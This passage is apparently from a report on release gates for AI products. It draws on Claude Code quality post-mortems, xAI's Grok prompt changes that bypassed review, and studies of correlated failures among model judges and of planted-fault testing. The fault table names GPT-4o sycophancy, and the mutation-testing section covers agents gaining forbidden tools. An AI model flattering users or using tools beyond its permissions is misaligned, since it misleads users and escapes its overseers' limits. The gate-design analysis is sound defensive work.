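In spring 2026, users again said Claude had got worse, this time in Claude Code. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model; the model and the servers were fine.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic accepted the trade-off. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says internal evaluations caught none of the three problems, but they had measured this drop in intelligence before release.

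A change that slightly lowers average quality can lower it much more on difficult work. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Claude Code displayed a notice about the lower default effort and let people change it back, but most didn't. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April, after 34 days, and called the reduction the wrong tradeoff.

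The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make resuming old sessions cheaper. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. As Claude worked with less and less of that record, it became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

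This bug got through code reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. To trigger it, a tester had to leave a session for an hour, come back and keep working. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the public build. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

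Afterwards, Anthropic ran its automatic reviewer on the faulty code. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. This result is promising, but one success on a known bug doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on ordinary changes.

The third change resembles the shop's. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so on 16 April Anthropic released it with a prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no regressions. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

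When a team runs many evaluations, one score may fall by chance, but the same fall in two models is harder to dismiss. Anthropic removed the limit instruction on 20 April. It says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing the instruction alone could have understated the harm, much as OpenAI's tests of the separate GPT-4o changes did.

The three problems affected different users at different times, and to outsiders they looked like a single general decline. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce them in its evaluations or in its staff's own use. The post-mortem appeared about seven weeks after the first change, according to LeadDev, and Fortune reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's responses before the post-mortem came out.

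Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public build. It says it will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep removing lines from the prompt to test their effects. It will gradually roll out any change that might make Claude less capable, with a soak period during which the change stays in limited use while engineers watch for problems.

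### An outside audit of the session files

One user had already tried to measure the decline from saved sessions. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyses 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo, whom LeadDev describes as a senior director of AI at AMD. The audit's most useful measure is the number of files Claude read per edit.

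| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files that Claude hadn't recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

Software can calculate this ratio from the logs without judging whether the code is good. A company could compare it between a canary group and its control within hours. A fall of two-thirds would be a good reason to look at the sessions, though it wouldn't prove harm, because a better model might need to read less.

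The timing doesn't fully fit Anthropic's explanation. The ratio dropped from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week, before any of the three changes. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, replying as bcherny, mentioned another change that could be relevant. Opus 4.6, launched on 9 February, began to set the length of its own thinking. Cherny said Anthropic had evaluated this carefully and that it tends to work better than a fixed allowance. The audit focuses largely on a March change that hid Claude's reasoning from users, but Cherny said this affected only the display.

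The audit is weak evidence of a cause. Claude wrote it from one user's logs, after losing many of the January ones. The table's percentages imply only about 1,160 edits in the good period, compared with about 14,900 in the bad one. The user's work also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more, on more projects, in early March.

One of the audit's most striking figures means very little. A script for catching Claude when it tried to stop too early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user wrote the script in response to those failures, so it probably wasn't running earlier. The audit gives good evidence that Claude's behaviour in these projects changed in mid-February, but its explanation for the change is poorly supported.

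### Prompt changes that went around the gates

Some prompt changes at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reached users of its chatbot Grok without proper review. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's public prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed a recently hired employee and said the company removed the line once people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025).

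In May, someone changed the prompt again to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that whoever made it had bypassed its prompt review process. The company promised extra checks and began publishing its prompts on GitHub.

In a third incident, in July, an update to code outside the prompt brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. A gate that runs only when someone edits the prompt file would have missed this. A more reliable check would compare the full text the model receives with the last approved version and block anything that differs. It would also have stopped the change in May, unless the person who made that change could switch off the check.

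### Why each fault got through

A gate can miss a fault because nobody measures it, because the measurement is too coarse, or because the fault doesn't occur in the test environment. Sometimes the gate raises a warning and people overrule it. The table applies these explanations to the seven faults at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Fault | Time in service | Main reason | Contributing reason |
|---|---|---|---|
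| GPT-4o: sycophancy | About 5 days | Not measured | Seen and overruled |
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days | Absent from the test environment | Measured too coarsely |
| Claude: stray characters | Up to 8 days | Measured too coarsely | Not measured directly |
| Claude: wrong results when sorting tokens | 10 to 18 days | Absent from the test environment | Measured too coarsely |
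| Claude Code: lower reasoning effort | 34 days | Seen and overruled | |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 15 days | Absent from the test environment | |
| Claude Code: length limit | 4 days | Not measured | Possibly measured too coarsely |

Some of these labels are debatable. The length limit might belong under coarse measurement if the original evaluations covered the same ability but had too few cases to reveal a 3% drop. The sorting fault is only partly a matter of environment, because a test server could have used an affected batch size by chance.

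More golden-set cases would have done little to catch most of the seven failures. A short program that looks for Thai in answers to English questions would have caught the stray characters. To test for sycophancy, a team could ask the model to judge the same business plan twice, once as the user's idea and once as a rival's, and check whether the verdict changes.

Anthropic already knew the new reasoning effort setting was slightly worse but misjudged how much users would mind, so better tests wouldn't have changed its decision. It might have helped to agree on a limit for how much quality could drop before the results came in, especially a separate limit for long and difficult tasks.

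It's harder to say how much weight OpenAI should have given its testers. Post-mortems cover releases that failed, so they include testers' correct warnings but not their doubts about releases that turned out fine. If testers have doubts about half of all candidates, letting any doubt block a launch would block half the candidates, probably including many good ones. A company can learn how often its testers are right by asking them to write down their doubts before every release, then checking a month later which ones users shared.

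## Combining the stages into one release decision

By the end of the canary, the shop has a golden-set score, results for five skills, an attack success rate, a log of shadow answers and several days of hand-off figures. Whoever combines these into one release decision should weigh each result according to which faults its stage can detect.

### Which stage can detect which fault

In this table, "yes" means the stage is suited to detecting the fault, and "maybe" means it detects the fault only under some condition, such as enough traffic or a grader that checks for it.

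| Fault | Golden set | Skill tests | Adversarial suite | Replay or shadow run | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known task failure | Yes | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Broken skill | Maybe | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Known attack | No | No | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| New attack | No | No | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Change of tone | Maybe | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Serving fault | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
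| Rare failure | No | No | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Slow harm | No | No | No | No | Maybe |

Even a "yes" is not a guarantee, since Claude's serving faults in 2025 got past a canary group. The "maybe" for slow harm assumes the team keeps comparing its canary groups for weeks after the release.

The table has no "yes" for new attacks, changes of tone, rare failures or slow harm. Doubling the golden set would help catch changes of tone only if a grader scored tone, and it would do almost nothing about the other three.

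### What another layer adds

Safety engineers often use the Swiss cheese model, in which an accident happens only when every layer of protection fails at once. If three stages each miss 30% of faults independently, all three miss 2.7% of faults (0.3³). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this depends on independence. Ten protections that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion times if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail on the same occasions.

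Release gates fall somewhere in between. Suppose 10% of faults are of a kind that no stage measures, as sycophancy was at OpenAI, and each stage still misses 30% of faults overall. Each stage must then miss about 22% of the measurable faults, because 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.222 = 0.30. The share that gets past all three is:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.222³ ≈ 0.11

Together, the three stages miss 11% of faults, four times as many as they would if their misses were independent. A fourth stage of the same kind would lower the miss rate only to 10.2%. A narrow test that caught 70% of the unmeasured faults and nothing else would lower it to 4%. On its own, that test would miss 93% of all faults, so a team that ranked its tests by how many faults each one catches would probably drop it.

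Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved a more general version of this. If a method misses fault i with probability θᵢ, two separate applications both miss it with probability θᵢ². The average of the squares is never less than the square of the average, so repeating a method never does better than independence would predict. A fault that survives the first pass is probably hard for that method to detect. Two different methods together can do better than independence would predict, because one may easily detect what the other misses.

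They illustrated this with two simulated railway-signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students looked for the faults by reading the code and 36 by testing it. A single reading missed 42.6% of the faults and one round of testing missed 48.3%. From these results, the researchers estimated what two passes would miss.

| Two passes | Estimated share missed | Share if independent |
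|---|---|---|
| Reading twice | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Testing twice | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One of each | 18.9% | 20.6% |

Although testing was the weaker method, adding it to a reading helped more than a second reading did. But for a program with a different mix of faults, Littlewood and colleagues estimated that testing twice would do very slightly better than testing once and reading once.

If the shop's golden set, skill tests and canary all use the same model grader, a wrong answer that the grader accepts can pass all three. Adding graders from other companies helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Together, the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected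 if their errors were independent.

Adding a different kind of check can catch more than adding another of the same kind. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two model judges screening an agent's actions each missed 10.5% of the dangerous ones and together missed 5.2%, while one judge and fixed rules together missed 1.3%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises a similar concern about software that models write, defend and test, because the same blind spots then affect all three jobs. If a model drafts the shop's prompt, writes its test cases and grades the answers, a plain database check on refunds is probably more useful than another model grader.

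### Thresholds and verdicts

A blocking gate stops a candidate automatically, while an advisory gate only gives a person something to consider. Blocking suits serious harms that the shop can measure reliably, such as a refund to the wrong account. The hand-off rate suits an advisory gate because a rise can be good or bad.

Averaging everything into one score would hide serious harms. *LLM Readiness Harness* calculates such a score from measures including task success, cost, speed and policy compliance. Even in its most cautious weighting, policy compliance counts for only 25%, so a candidate that broke the policy every time could still score 0.75 out of 1. The harness therefore blocks any candidate that fails its policy gate, whatever its score.

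*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* sets a threshold for each of five measures. For example, at least 80% of tasks must succeed and at least 95% of safety tests must pass. The gate promotes a build that meets all five thresholds and rolls back one that falls below 70% of any threshold. It holds any other build for engineers to examine.

Using the same 70% for every measure is hard to defend. A build that failed a third of its safety tests would get the same verdict, hold, as one that was slightly short on task success. It makes more sense to set the limits by the harm involved. For the shop, they could look like this, with each loss measured against the current version:

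| Harm | Example | Promote | Hold | Reject or roll back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | A refund to a stranger | No cases | A case that nobody has checked yet | One confirmed case |
| Serious | A wrong answer about returns | Loss shown to be under 2 points | Result unclear | Loss shown to be over 2 points |
| Minor | An answer that is too long | Loss shown to be under 5 points | Anything else | Never for this alone |

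With only 400 cases, the shop will often get an unclear result on serious harms. Each hold therefore needs an owner, a deadline and a decision about what further evidence would settle it. Otherwise, held candidates will pile up until someone approves them all without that evidence.

The release decision applies to the whole configuration. Alenezi points out that an older model may need its original search index or data processing, so rolling back the model alone can create a combination that nobody has tested. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also counts tool permissions and approval policies as part of a release. If the shop raised the refund limit along with the new prompt, a rollback has to restore the old limit too.

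### Overrides and objections

Any gate that produces false alarms needs an override. *AURA* (2026) describes a system in which language models suggest changes to recommendation software. A named person owns every change that ships and can dismiss the model's suggestion. The shop could likewise let a named person override a gate and take responsibility for that decision. Whoever wrote a change shouldn't override a gate that blocked it, and nobody should be able to override the limits on severe harm during a normal release.

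Whoever overrides a gate should write down why, and the team should check a month later whether the gate had caught a real problem. If 19 of 20 overridden alarms were false, the threshold is probably too strict. If half were real, too many people are overriding the gate.

Objections such as "it feels slightly off" need their own rule, because OpenAI's testers had nothing more specific to offer when the numbers looked good. One option is to let any tester's objection hold a promotion for one working day. During that day, the tester looks for conversations that show the problem, and the team tries to write a small test for it. Then someone outside the team decides whether to promote. The shop can adopt this rule before it knows how often its testers are right, because a mistaken objection delays a release by only a day.

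### What an urgent fix may skip

Suppose the shop finds that its assistant is promising refunds for sale items. The safest response is usually to restore a configuration that has already served customers, after checking that it can read the current data. If no earlier version is suitable, the shop can switch off the refund skill and send those requests to staff. That could add as many as 5,000 hand-offs a day to the usual 10,000, which staff could probably handle for a few hours but not for a week.

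A newly written prompt is riskier, because the person writing it is tired and in a hurry. If the fault misleads 500 customers a day, an hour of testing means only about 21 more misled customers, so the shop should still run the quick tests. These should include the incident's own test cases, the checks for severe harm and the fixed attacks. The shop can then run a shortened canary to catch crashes.

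The shop still has to run the tests it skipped, preferably by the next day. An emergency release could expire automatically unless someone confirms that it has passed them. Without a deadline, the emergency prompt may stay in service for months, and teams may start to call ordinary changes urgent.

### Light gates or heavy ones

Light gates save time and money. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, each extra test added about six seconds. At that speed, running 400 cases five times each would take more than three hours, though the shop could run many at once. Bhardwaj estimates that 50 scenarios with 100 trials each could cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check if every run is a long task on a leading model. The trials in Bhardwaj's own experiment were much cheaper, averaging three cents each.

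False alarms are a stronger argument for light gates. If each of five independent stages blocks 5% of harmless candidates, together they block 23%. Suppose five of every 100 candidates are harmful and the gates catch 90% of those. The gates will block four or five harmful candidates and about 21 harmless ones, so roughly five blocks in six will be false alarms. Engineers who see this will start to retry failed tests or override them without investigating. Slow gates also lead teams to bundle several changes into one release.

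The argument for heavy gates is that a rollback can't undo some harms, such as money sent to the wrong person or an address given to a stalker. It is strongest where a wrong answer could injure someone. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* considers clinical and research software, where a full randomised trial of every new feature may not be feasible. It suggests starting with a shadow run for high-risk uses.

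It makes sense for the shop to keep most gates light and make them stricter where the assistant moves money or reveals personal data. An edit to the product-advice skill may need only its own suite, a golden-set run and a short canary, while a new model needs every stage. Alenezi similarly reserves human approval for consequential cases, which leaves reviewers more time for each one.

### Two studies of whole pipelines

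*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* reports on 38 test runs of a marketing analysis assistant, covering more than 20 internal releases over four weeks. The gate promoted the build in 36 runs, rolled it back in two and never used the hold verdict. It would have promoted the other two builds as well, but only 50% of their research answers cited a source, and the gate required 80%.

This is weak evidence that the gate catches regressions. The two failures were the first two runs of the study, so they could not have regressed from an earlier run. The paper calls them severe because they fell below the gate's own limit. It also notes that no promoted build led to a later rollback, but the system had no outside customers who could have found what the gate missed. Average task success was 98%, so a build could have lost 17 points and still met the 80% threshold.

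Two people and a language model also graded 60 of the answers without seeing whether the gate had passed them. The two people agreed with each other on 83% of the answers, but one agreed with the gate on only 67% and the other on 63%. Some disagreement was inevitable, because the gate had rejected 16 of the answers for being slow, which a reader can't see. More worryingly, the language model rejected nine of the 40 answers that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features and replies that broke off early.

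*LLM Readiness Harness*, also by Alexandre Maiorano, is a more direct test because it uses deliberately planted prompt faults. The gate rejected all four faulty versions, but a gate that caught only 47% of such faults would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. The experiment also included no harmless changes, so it can't show how often the gate raises false alarms.

In the same paper, an ordinary revision of the ticket prompt made the system faster but lowered the share of tickets that met the policy from 97.3% to 89.0% in one collection and from 95.7% to 87.5% in the other. That drop is about as large as the one from a deliberately planted fault that the gate rejected, and four times as large as the one from another. The paper discusses the revision mainly in terms of speed and routing accuracy, and a team that looked only at those results might well have released it.

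### Planting faults to measure a gate

A company usually learns of a miss only when a customer complains, so it can't calculate its gate's miss rate from releases alone. It can estimate the rate by planting a known number of faults. The shop could prepare 40 faulty configurations, for example by deleting a rule, swapping two skill descriptions or making the order lookup return an error. If the gate rejects 34 of them, the estimated miss rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 29%. The shop should also submit 40 harmless changes, such as rewordings that keep the meaning, to estimate the false alarm rate.

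Running a harmless change through the gate also tests the gate's own code. For example, it would expose a mistake in the pseudocode in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, which treats a higher number as better for every measure, including response time. A team that copied the pseudocode unchanged would reject fast builds.

If the shop runs every planted fault through every offline stage, it can also count the faults that more than one stage misses. Suppose the golden set and the skill tests each miss 12 of the 40 faults. If their misses were independent, both would miss about four of the same faults (0.3 × 0.3 × 40). If both miss the same nine, the second stage adds little, and the shop should look for a different kind of test.

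Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) ran the largest experiment of this kind, reported in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*. They took ten multi-agent systems and made 1,084 faulty versions, each with one change. They then compared test suites that imitated common practice, counting only faults that at least one possible test could expose.

| Planted fault | Developer's quick tests | Task-success tests |
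|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 72% caught | 56% caught |
| An agent can use a forbidden tool | 56% | 50% |
| An agent's instructions are missing | 38% | 32% |

Ordinary tests check whether an agent does its job, so they can miss an agent that has gained a forbidden power but still does its job well. Finding that fault takes a test that tries to make the agent misuse the power. The shop therefore needs at least one such test for every prohibition in its prompt. These suites were built by simple rules and run on one small model, so the percentages may not carry over to tests that a real team has refined for years.

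Planted faults can make a gate look more effective than it is, because people plant faults they can easily imagine, and they have usually written tests for those already. For example, a developer who deletes the sale-item rule knows that the golden set has a sale-jacket case. Few people would think to plant a fault that appears only when a customer returns to a chat after an hour, as a fault in Claude Code did.

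*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) discards faults that a project's existing tests catch and keeps the rest if some other test can expose them. The shop could filter faults the same way to find out what its later stages add. The result wouldn't estimate the miss rate for ordinary faults, because the early tests would have missed every fault that remained.

Faults from real incidents test a release gate better than invented ones. A team can remove the test cases it wrote in response to an old incident, restore the configuration that caused it, and run that configuration through the current gate. If the configuration passes, the team has fixed that one fault but is likely to miss the next one like it.
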